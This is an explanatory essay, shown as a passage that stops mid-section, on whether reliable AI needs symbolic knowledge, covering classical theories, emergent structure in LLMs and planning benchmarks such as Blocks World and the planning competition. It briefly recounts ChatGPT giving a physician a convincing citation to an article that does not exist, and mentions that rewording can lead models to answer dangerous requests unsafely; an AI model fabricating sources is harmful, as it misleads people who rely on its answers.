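# Does reliable understanding require symbolic knowledge and formal reasoning? Classical AI systems and large language models compared

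## Two ways of giving a machine knowledge, and four meanings of "needed"

Artificial intelligence has two long-standing ways of giving a machine knowledge. In symbolic AI, also known as classical AI, people write down facts and rules in a formal language, and a program derives conclusions from them. In the other, people train a neural network. A learning procedure uses examples to adjust the network's numbers, called "weights", until its outputs are right. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn mainly from text.

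Symbolic systems led the field early on, and neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s, but the belief that machines need symbols has survived. In 2025 the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. The vast majority said no, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, and most thought it would also take a lot of symbolic AI. That vote is hard to interpret because "symbols are needed" can mean four different things, and someone can believe one and deny the others. It can be a claim about how engineers should build a system, what goes on inside it, what tools it uses, or how people check its answers.

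### Deducing that Andorra has borders

A very small example shows how the two approaches differ. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that anyone who knows that countries have borders, and that Andorra is a country, can infer that Andorra has borders. A rule base, meaning a program with a store of facts and rules, would hold two expressions:

- For every x: Country(x) → HasBorders(x)
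- Country(Andorra)

"Country", "HasBorders" and "Andorra" are symbols, discrete marks that combine into larger expressions. The program also has an inference rule, modus ponens, for making new expressions from old ones. Given "if P then Q" and "P", it adds "Q". The program matches Country(x) against the stored fact Country(Andorra), which sets x to Andorra, and then adds HasBorders(Andorra) to its store. Replacing "Andorra" with "Zib" throughout would not change any step, because the matching depends only on the shape of the expressions, not on the country they describe.

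Two properties, soundness and completeness, make such methods attractive. Premises entail a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible situation where the premises are true. UT Austin's *Soundness and Completeness* defines a method as sound if the premises entail everything it derives, and complete if it derives everything the premises entail. Modus ponens is sound but not complete on its own. For example, "P or Q" and "not P" together entail Q, but modus ponens cannot derive Q from them.

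Sound and complete methods exist for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every x" and "there is an x". According to lecture notes from UW–Madison, such a method will eventually confirm any sentence that the premises entail, but it may run forever on a sentence that they don't. When designers have to give up either soundness or completeness, they usually give up completeness.

A sound rule guarantees a true conclusion only if the sentences it starts from are true. A reasoning program of this kind has only its stored sentences and, as notes from UMBC put it, no independent access to the world. If those sentences include "countries have land borders" and "Iceland is a country", the same sound rule yields the false conclusion that Iceland has a land border.

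### Predicting the next word

A language model given the text "Countries have borders. Andorra is a country. So Andorra has" splits it into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through many layers of weights. It then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "borders" gets most of the probability, it will most likely come next. Nobody wrote modus ponens into the program or entered a fact about Andorra.

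The weights come from training. For a training text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the learning procedure adjusts the weights to maximise

∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next, given all the tokens before it. Multiplying those probabilities together gives the model's probability for the whole text, so maximising the sum of their logarithms makes the training text as probable as possible. Suppose the next token is "borders". If the model gave it a probability of 0.8, it adds about −0.22 to the sum. At 0.01 it adds about −4.6, and the procedure has much more to gain by changing the weights.

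This formula does not include truth or validity. Drawing inferences helps only where it improves prediction, and for Andorra it may not be necessary, since plenty of text already says that Andorra borders France and Spain. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) ran into this difficulty with BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that fill in missing words. The models were highly consistent in treating borders as mutual, so that if Togo borders Ghana, then Ghana borders Togo. But an encyclopedia article on a country always names its neighbours, so the test could not show whether the models had applied a rule or memorised both statements. Articles rarely list all the countries smaller than the one they describe, and when tested on size, the models contradicted themselves, giving both Brazil as smaller than Russia and Russia as smaller than Brazil.

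### Training on answers that a program can check

"Statistical pattern completion" is a common short description of language models. It fits the formula above well, but it doesn't cover all the training that developers now do. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe the later stages of training for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, counts as the first. Developers often begin by training the model on step-by-step solutions that people wrote. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

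The scorer can be a second network trained to predict which attempts people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can be a verifier, a program that checks an answer against a formal standard, for example by running the model's code on a set of tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and training maximises the average reward over the model's own answers.

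That is a different target. Next-token training rewards a model for matching text that somebody else wrote. With a verifier, a line of working that no person ever wrote gains probability if it ends in the right answer, and a fluent, typical-looking one that ends in a wrong answer loses it. The model still emits one token at a time from a probability distribution, so "statistical" remains true of the output. "Pattern completion" leaves out what the second stage of training selects for, which is passing the check. (Passing a weak check is not the same as being right, of course.)

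The model's written working, or chain of thought, also matters because the model can use it as scratch paper. Kempt and Lavie cite a theoretical result that transformers, the network design behind most LLMs, can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they answer at once. They also cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as the written steps. So a chain of thought is not a derivation like a rule base's, because each line need not follow from the one before and the calculation may happen outside the visible text.

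A verifier is a symbolic program. Even if a reasoning model uses no formal component when it answers a question, it may have gained much of its skill from training in which a verifier scored its attempts.

### Three classic claims

The strongest statement that intelligence requires symbols comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a Turing Award lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon (1975) define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions made of symbols and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Newell and Simon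 hypothesize that a "physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

"Sufficient" means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon insisted that this was an empirical claim and could be false. They supported sufficiency with twenty years of working programs. They gave two arguments for necessity. The first was that programs modelled on people thinking aloud had reproduced human problem solving. The second was that the hypothesis had no serious competitor, since behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, they said, were too vague to count as one. This second argument has held up least well, because a language model is an entirely specific mechanism and does many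 of the things that the hypothesis was meant to explain. It is either the missing competitor or, less obviously, a physical symbol system itself.

A second claim looks similar but is stronger. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, stated what he thought most AI researchers of the time believed and named it the knowledge representation hypothesis. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, splits one version of it into three parts: an intelligent process contains language-like structures that represent what it knows; an inner process computes with them; and that inner process reacts only to their form, not their meaning. So if a machine knows that Andorra is a country, some component of it must be readable as the sentence "Andorra is a country", and that same component must help cause the machine's answers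 to questions about Andorra. The rule base meets this condition trivially. A network might have plenty of internal structure but no component that anyone could identify as the Andorra sentence. Smith was not persuaded of the hypothesis, but adopted it as a working assumption because he thought it deserved attention.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the field's history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In the pattern he describes, building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, general methods that benefit from ever cheaper computation. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern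 about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that people should build in only the methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

The essay is about a page long, and Sutton picked the cases. They also show something narrower than readers often take from them. The chess program that won in 1997 had the rules of chess built in and searched through explicitly represented positions. That is more or less what Newell and Simon thought a symbol system should do, since the second half of their lecture argues that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. The program's win was a defeat for hand-coded expertise but not for symbols. Even in vision, Sutton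 allows that modern networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which people built in.

### Four claims under one name

Sutton, then, was not denying quite what Newell and Simon had asserted. At least four different claims go by the name "symbols are needed":

- The design claim: engineers must build symbols and rules into the system.
- The structure claim: a capable system must have symbol-like structure inside it, whether engineers put it there or training produced it.
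- The tool claim: the system must be able to call formal tools, such as a calculator or a solver, a program that searches for the answer to a problem stated in a formal language.
- The checking claim: people need a formal check in order to know that an answer is right.

Sutton rejects the design claim. Newell and Simon's "necessary" expresses the structure claim, because a system that analysis shows to be a symbol system could have become one by any route, including training. The two positions are compatible.

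There is now some direct evidence for that combination. Structure matters because a sentence is more than its words: add up one vector each for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", and the total is the same as for "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem in the way that a formula from cognitive science suggests. The formula pairs the vector fᵢ for each element with a vector rᵢ for its position, multiplies the two into a matrix, adds up the matrices, and stretches the result into a single vector:

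W(∑ᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The researchers fitted the formula to a trained network's internal vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the formula's output, and the network's behaviour changed little if at all. They found such structure in all seven LLMs they examined, and they could also edit it. When the input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's slot to the object's, and the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

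Nobody had designed that structure into the networks, so the result is evidence for the structure claim and against the design claim, though it settles neither. Finding the structure in seven models does not prove that a capable model must have it. The formula also covers only the expressions, which are half of a symbol system. The network still used its own processes to operate on them, and the experiment gives no evidence that those processes are sound.

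Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, are more cautious about what happens inside networks, although McCoy is an author of both papers. People once took the ability to recombine familiar parts as a sign of symbols in the mind. For example, anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Networks now recombine parts too. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If systems without built-in symbols pass the old tests, passing them no longer shows which mechanism a system uses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols may describe the problem a mind or a network has to solve, while the mechanism that solves it is less tidy.

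The claim that building symbols in helps is weaker than the design claim and easier to defend. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao gives an example in the Scientific American article, which first appeared in Nature. On a task that involves answering questions about how objects in a scene relate to each other, a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's system, which recognises the objects with a neural network and reasons about them with a symbolic algorithm, needs a tenth as many, and with a hundredth as many it still reaches 92%. Since the neural system can also reach 99%, the symbols reduced the training data needed for this task but were not indispensable.

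Someone who rejects both the design claim and the structure claim can still accept the tool claim, just as one can think a person needs a calculator without thinking the person's brain contains one. For example, a language model can translate a word problem into Python code, have a computer run it, and report the result. Marcus's case for "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural and symbolic parts, covers both arrangements like this one and systems that integrate the parts much more closely. But Sutton told Nature that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is probably a mistake.

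The checking claim is about people, and Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it will outlast the others. Sun says that every computational model simplifies reality and that explicit symbolic reasoning compensates for what the simplification left out, so richer models need less of it. A traffic light, for example, reduces all the positions, speeds and intentions at a busy crossroads to three colours because drivers cannot process the rest. Self-driving cars that tracked everything could work out directly whether it was safe to go, but pedestrians, engineers and regulators would still want the light. Symbols would then move from the machine's internal reasoning to the interface between the machine and the people around it.

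This is a thought experiment, not a measured result, and cases where everything is visible make it look stronger than it is. In chess, the rules and the position on the board leave nothing out, yet choosing a move is still hard. Newell and Simon noted that testing for checkmate is easy, but nobody has a procedure that simply generates winning moves, so the player has to search. Even with a complete model of a situation, its consequences still have to be worked out. Sun could answer that a trained network shortens the search, as Google's Go program AlphaGo showed. But some search remains, as it does in long proofs and long plans.

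Kempt and Lavie approach the structure claim differently. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that it can be purely a matter of behaviour. On this definition, a model that imitates thinking aloud, tries a path, detects an error and corrects it is reasoning, whether or not it understands any symbols. They consider the objection that language models lack experience of the world, so they form no causal expectations and cannot strictly deduce anything. They reply partly that the models do correct themselves, and partly that most people, most of the time, also rely on habits they never worked out from principles. This seems a reasonable way to use the word "reasoning", but it does not settle the practical question of reliability. Kempt and Lavie acknowledge this, calling simulated reasoning brittle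 and not very reliable.

### Testing for reliable understanding

Lenat and Marcus concede that "understanding" is hard to define, but reliability is easier. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering: whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, how well it performs when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. It also warns that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. Four tests matter most when comparing a rule base with a language model on a reasoning problem: whether the answers are correct, whether they stay stable when the problem is reworded or its terms are renamed, how the system performs on larger instances, and whether someone can detect its failures.

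Correctness comes first and proves least. A right answer about Andorra may come from inference or from memory.

Changing the words helps to separate the two, and it exposes opposite weaknesses in rule bases and language models. Renaming cannot affect a rule base, which treats "Zib" exactly as it treats "Andorra", but rewording can make it fail. The question "Does the principality have a frontier?" matches nothing in the store unless somebody has entered that principalities are countries and that frontiers are borders. Language models usually handle rewording well. Griffiths and colleagues report no extreme sensitivity to phrasing in current models, though changes of capitalisation, spelling or tone can still lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Renaming is the harder test for an LLM, because with an invented name the model cannot use what it learned in training about the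 real one.

Larger instances test whether a system has a general method or a shortcut that happens to fit small cases. The Andorra argument, for example, could be made three rules long, then thirty, then three hundred. At any length, a sound rule base will return only conclusions that its premises entail, though it may run out of time or memory before it reaches one. A drop in a language model's accuracy as the chain grows does not prove that the model never had the rule. People fail on deeply nested sentences too, and linguists usually blame limited memory, not ignorance of grammar. Griffiths and colleagues think the same explanation may apply to some failures of neural networks. A fair test therefore has to distinguish a system that does not know the procedure from one that lacks the capacity to carry it out.

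It also matters whether anyone can tell that an answer is wrong. Lenat and Marcus recount how a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising claim and received a convincing reference, with a real journal and real authors' names, but discovered on looking for the article that it did not exist. One remedy is calibration, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes as whether a system is correct when it is confident. Another is to hand the answer to a verifier. A rule base's answers are easier to check, since it either finds no derivation or produces one that a person can inspect line by line, down to the premises. However, inspecting the steps will not catch a false premise, so the conclusion that Iceland has a land border could still have a valid derivation.

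## Planning: Blocks World and the planning competition

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Symbolic AI researchers have studied it since the 1960s and have written fast, general programs for it. Planning is also a good test for language models, because a program can check any proposed plan step by step and researchers can generate new problems of any size. In 2023 the best language model solved about one in eight test problems. Within three years another model had solved slightly more problems than the winners of the planning competition.

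### Facts, actions and a six-step plan

The standard toy example is Blocks World, or Blocksworld, where a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B both stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A classical planner stores the starting situation, or state, as a set of facts:

on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(C), clear(B), handempty

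"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. Any fact missing from the set counts as false.

The usual way to describe actions comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson presented in 1971. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the arm can perform it, an add list of facts that it makes true, and a delete list of facts that it makes false. Taking C off A looks like this:

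- Action: unstack(C, A)
- Preconditions: on(C, A), clear(C), handempty
- Add list: holding(C), clear(A)
- Delete list: on(C, A), clear(C), handempty

To apply the action, the planner checks that all the preconditions are in the current set, removes the facts on the delete list and adds those on the add list. Blocks World has three more actions: put-down, pick-up (from the table) and stack. People now write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the kinds of facts and actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains the goal.

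This particular problem is the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. It defeated early planners that worked on one goal at a time. The quickest way to get B onto C is to put it there at once, but that buries A under two blocks. The quickest way to get A onto B is to move C aside and then stack A, but then B can't move until A comes off again. The shortest plan has to switch between the two goals:

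| Step | Action | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack(C, A) | on(C, A), clear(C), handempty | holding(C), clear(A) |
| 2 | put-down(C) | holding(C) | ontable(C), clear(C), handempty |
| 3 | pick-up(B) | ontable(B), clear(B), handempty | holding(B) |
| 4 | stack(B, C) | holding(B), clear(C) | on(B, C), clear(B), handempty |
| 5 | pick-up(A) | ontable(A), clear(A), handempty | holding(A) |
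| 6 | stack(A, B) | holding(A), clear(B) | on(A, B), clear(A), handempty |

Step 1 is progress towards A on B. The plan then leaves that goal alone until B is in place.

### Searching with an estimate that is too low

In the starting state, the arm can only take C off A or pick up B. Each action leads to a new state with its own options, and the number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks can be arranged in almost 59 million. So planners use a heuristic, which estimates how many actions remain between a state and the goal, and they explore the states with the lowest estimates first.

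One common estimate of plan length comes from ignoring the delete lists. In this relaxed problem, facts never go away, which makes a plan easy to find. Five actions solve the relaxed Sussman anomaly: unstack(C, A), pick-up(A), stack(A, B), pick-up(B), stack(B, C). A real arm could not pick up A while still holding C, but the relaxed problem allows it because "handempty" never disappears. It also allows the arm to pull B out from under A, because "clear(B)" never disappears. The shortest real plan has to put C down as well, so it takes six actions. The shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan, since any real plan also works when no facts disappear.

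Here, an estimate that is too low sends the search the wrong way. After the arm takes C off A, the estimate is five, which is correct. After it picks up B, the estimate is four, although the true number is seven. A planner that always follows the lowest estimate will pick up B, then stack it on C, where the estimate is still four. The only move left is to take B off again, which returns the planner to a state it has already visited. Because it keeps a record of visited states, it drops this branch and goes back to taking C off A. The bad estimate wastes some time but does not make the answer wrong.

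This kind of search is sound because it returns a plan only after checking the preconditions of every step. It is also complete if it never discards an unexplored state and has enough time and memory. Because the number of states is finite, the search eventually reaches the goal or runs out of states, and running out proves that no plan exists.

The estimates are surprisingly good for something so crude. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) used a version that estimates each goal fact separately and adds the results. For the Sussman anomaly, that gives three for A on B and two for B on C, so again five. Unlike the shortest relaxed plan, this version can overestimate, because it counts an action twice if it serves two goals. On small problems from three domains, its difficulty ranking had an average correlation of 0.931 with the ranking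 by true plan length, compared with 0.400 for a neural network they had built to estimate difficulty.

### The frame problem, and who writes the domain file

The delete and add lists also solve a problem in early attempts to reason about action in logic. The statement "after the arm takes C off A, it is holding C" does not imply that B is still on the table, or that it isn't. In ordinary first-order logic, someone has to state that separately, along with everything else the action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. With 50 actions and 200 kinds of fact, a full description could need close to 10,000 statements about what does not change.

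STRIPS avoids them by assuming that an action changes only what is on its lists. Nobody has to write this assumption down, because it follows from how the program updates its set of facts. STRIPS also assumes that each action has a single, known outcome and that nothing happens except the planner's own actions.

Whoever writes the domain file must therefore think of every effect. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) includes a domain about placing patients in hospital beds, in which discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty. If the file omitted that effect, a planner could assign the next patient to the dirty bed, and a program that checked the plan against the same file would approve it. The valid derivation that Iceland has a land border has the same weakness. The person who writes the file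 is still left with the broader question behind the frame problem, which is how a reasoner knows which consequences matter.

Planners start after someone has specified the objects, facts and actions in their world. A language model may be able to work without that specification, because it was trained on a great deal of text about things like hospitals and beds. But language models did poorly in the first systematic tests of whether they could also do the planning.

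### The case that language models cannot plan

In the summer of 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began testing GPT-3 on problems like those in the International Planning Competition. This work led to *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests built around Blocks World and Logistics, a domain about moving packages. The tests cover producing plans and related skills such as checking a plan, predicting its result and revising it after an unexpected change. *PlanBench* also includes disguised versions of both domains, which replace the names with misleading words or random strings. In one of its examples, GPT-4 has to put an orange block on a red one. Its plan is valid but uses six actions when four would be enough, because it first takes the red block off a blue one unnecessarily.

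Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans, averaged across domains, ran without errors and reached the goal. An earlier version of the study, also from 2023, put the models of the time at about 3%. On Blocks World problems with three to five blocks, given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600, or 34.3%. It solved 4.3% with misleading names and 2% with random names.

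Two other results support the same conclusion. GPT-4 did worse on Blocks World problems written in PDDL, the notation that planners require, than on the same problems in English. After further training on 1,000 solved Blocks World problems, GPT-3 solved only about 20% of new ones. People did much better than the models, though the comparison covered only the simplest domain.

In Communications of the ACM in 2023, Kambhampati argued that nothing about the training of LLMs suggests they can do principled reasoning, which often requires difficult search. He described what they do as "universal approximate retrieval", which means producing something close to material they have seen. A right answer can come from either reasoning or retrieval, as with Andorra. Kambhampati therefore compared tests of reasoning to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have revealed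 how a candidate thinks but now mostly reveals who has practised. He used renaming to tell reasoning and retrieval apart, and he took the collapse in GPT-4's scores as strong evidence of retrieval.

Kambhampati also offered explanations for how other researchers had raised the scores. He argued that training a model on solved problems only replaces planning with recall. If a person keeps prompting the model until the plan is right, he argued, the person is doing the planning, much as Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to its questioner. Asking a model to criticise its own plans works only if it is better at checking plans than at making them, and he saw no reason to believe that it is.

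He thought many published claims were based on confusing knowledge about plans with a plan that someone could carry out. A model can list what goes into a wedding without arranging the steps so that none of them spoils another, and a reader can find the plan plausible without checking for such conflicts. The Sussman anomaly is roughly the smallest problem in which steps interfere in this way. He saw a use for language models as a source of candidate plans for a sound checker to accept or reject, an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo.

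The renaming test is the strongest part of this argument, because it could have come out differently and still could with a later model. The point about further training is weaker, because if every gain from training counts as better memory, no trained system could ever show that it plans. It would be fairer to test whether the gain carries over to problems unlike those in the training set.

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, Kambhampati's group tested it on the same problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the group said that the poor results of ordinary LLMs supported its belief that approximate retrieval alone cannot solve planning generally and robustly. That argument does not rule out planning by reasoning models, which can use their written working to try an action, note the resulting state and go back. Reasoning models did score higher. In *Can LLM-Reasoning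 Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking each solved 63.4% of the test problems.

### Language models against the competition winners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The Blocks World tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The language models received the PDDL domain and task files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had one attempt at each task without tools. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL, the standard plan-checking program.

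For comparison, they ran three classical planners: LAMA, a common baseline; DecStar, which won the competition's track for fast planning; and Scorpion Maidu, which won the track for satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts, however long. Each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The numbers below are tasks solved. "Renamed" means that random strings replaced the names of all objects, actions and kinds of fact, which doesn't change the planners' results.

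| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
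| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every planner on the original tasks and came within three tasks of the best planner on the renamed ones. GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA on the original tasks but not on the renamed ones. This level of performance is recent. Among older models, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original tasks and none of the renamed ones. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, solved 157 original tasks and 93 renamed ones.

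A lead of eleven tasks out of 360, with one attempt at each, is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner overall. The comparison also depends on the choice of opponent, since someone who ran all three planners and kept the best total in each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The result is still important because a system without a built-in planner, state-tracker or search procedure did about as well as programs that specialists had refined over decades. That counts heavily against the design claim, at least for planning of this kind. Symbols were still involved, because the models worked from PDDL files that people had designed.

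Results also differed widely between domains. The planners were far ahead in Rovers, clearly ahead in Miconic and Sokoban, and slightly ahead in Transport with the original names. All three planners solved every Miconic task, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps, which suggests that the problems are simple but long. The models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a path to a gate, collecting spanners to tighten nuts, and each spanner works only once. LAMA relies on estimates that ignore delete lists. These estimates miss the difficulty because they count a used spanner as still usable and the worker as still at every place already visited. That probably explains why LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved them all.

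The planners need far less computing power and memory. They run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. When planners can handle a problem and somebody has already written the PDDL, there is little practical reason to use a language model.

### What renaming shows now

These models' scores fall much less on Kambhampati's renaming test than GPT-4's did. Renaming cut GPT-4's score on Blocks World from about 34% to 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by under 6%, on much larger problems. GPT-5's fell by about a quarter, so names still matter a good deal to some models. Even Gemini needed many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

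Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's working on the renamed tasks and found that it often recognised the domain from its structure, for example identifying a grid with pushable objects as Sokoban. A defender of the retrieval argument could therefore reply that renaming no longer disguises the tasks. However, Gemini lost seven tasks in total across the four domains it consistently recognised (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), and the same number across the four it never recognised. If recognition were rescuing its performance, it should have lost more tasks in the unrecognised domains.

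The comparison is inconclusive. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, note that Google's interface shows only a high-level summary of Gemini's working, so the model may have recognised more than the summary shows. Recognising the domain would also not give Gemini a plan to recall, since nobody has published one for this particular arrangement of 400 blocks. The model could retrieve a strategy, such as putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which Gemini often used. It would still have to carry out that strategy for hundreds of steps without losing track of a block, and a definition of "retrieval" broad enough to cover all of that would no longer exclude planning.

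### A solved task and a trustworthy plan

The totals in the table measure coverage, the number of tasks for which a system found a valid plan. They do not measure soundness, which means never returning an invalid plan. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 115, but their failures are not equally harmful. A planner that runs out of time or memory returns no plan, so the user knows it has failed. A language model may return a 200-step plan that looks valid even though step 180 is impossible.

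Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many of the 115 failures were wrong plans and how many were missing plans. If all were wrong, nearly a third of the plans Gemini returned would be wrong, but its coverage would be the same as if all were missing.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues sorted the failures of older, non-reasoning models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They gave the models 50 tasks in plain English and checked the plans against a PDDL file that the models never saw. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Of the plans that failed, 89% contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. Hardly any output was garbled, and the models wrongly declared a task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. The typical failure was therefore a well-formed plan with an illegal step. Debnath and colleagues saw a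 similar pattern in a smaller test. As they renamed more of the facts in Blocks World, the share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, but the model never declined to answer.

The models did even worse when they could act step by step and check the current state at any time. The success rate of GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from 78% to 40%. The models checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though an illegal action ended the attempt and the instructions advised checking when unsure. Adding a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed each action, did not help. The critic saw the same history as the model it was reviewing and could not check the state itself. These results show that a success rate gives little information about how a system fails, though the rates may not hold for reasoning models.

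Running VAL on Gemini's output fixes the soundness problem. A system that discards every plan VAL rejects solves the same 245 tasks and never returns an invalid plan. Checking also takes little compute, since VAL only follows one sequence of actions and does no searching. This is good evidence for the checking claim. However, VAL needs the domain file, and a user who has a correct one could have run a planner instead. If there is no domain file, perhaps because the problem is an ordinary request in English, the language model can still produce a plan, but VAL can't check it. A language model can write a domain file, but then somebody has to check the file.

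### Failing in a corridor

A model might also fail on long plans that involve no real choices. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the simplest possible Sokoban puzzles. The player stands at one end of a corridor, the goal is at the other end and a single box lies between them. The solution is to repeat one move until the box reaches the goal. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long and appeared in four orientations. Each model received one worked example and had a limit of 32,768 tokens.

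GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B all coped with short corridors and then declined steeply once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. In long corridors they almost always failed. Monti and colleagues trace this mainly to counting. If a model has a small probability p of miscounting at each square, it gets a corridor of length ℓ right with a probability of about

(1 − p)^ℓ

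With p at 2%, that is 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. In many of the long attempts, the model repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens. A classical planner avoids this by keeping a list of the states it has visited.

Monti and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the results reveal a fundamental limit on planning ahead, because GPT-5 produced a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. In that study's PDDL files, every location and object has a name, while a SokoBench map is a row of identical characters, which language models are bad at counting. SokoBench's scoring is also strict, since an answer one move too long counts as completely wrong. The corridors do show that a model can fail a trivial problem by misreading it.

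A follow-up test supports this reading. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a correct domain file and access to a real planner, so it only had to write the task file. Its scores improved only modestly. The task files were nearly always grammatical, but many described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong puzzle.

### Claims about every possible plan

Following a plan is enough to show that it is valid, but showing that a task is impossible, or that a plan is the shortest, requires knowing something about all the other possible plans. Language models have made much less progress on such questions.

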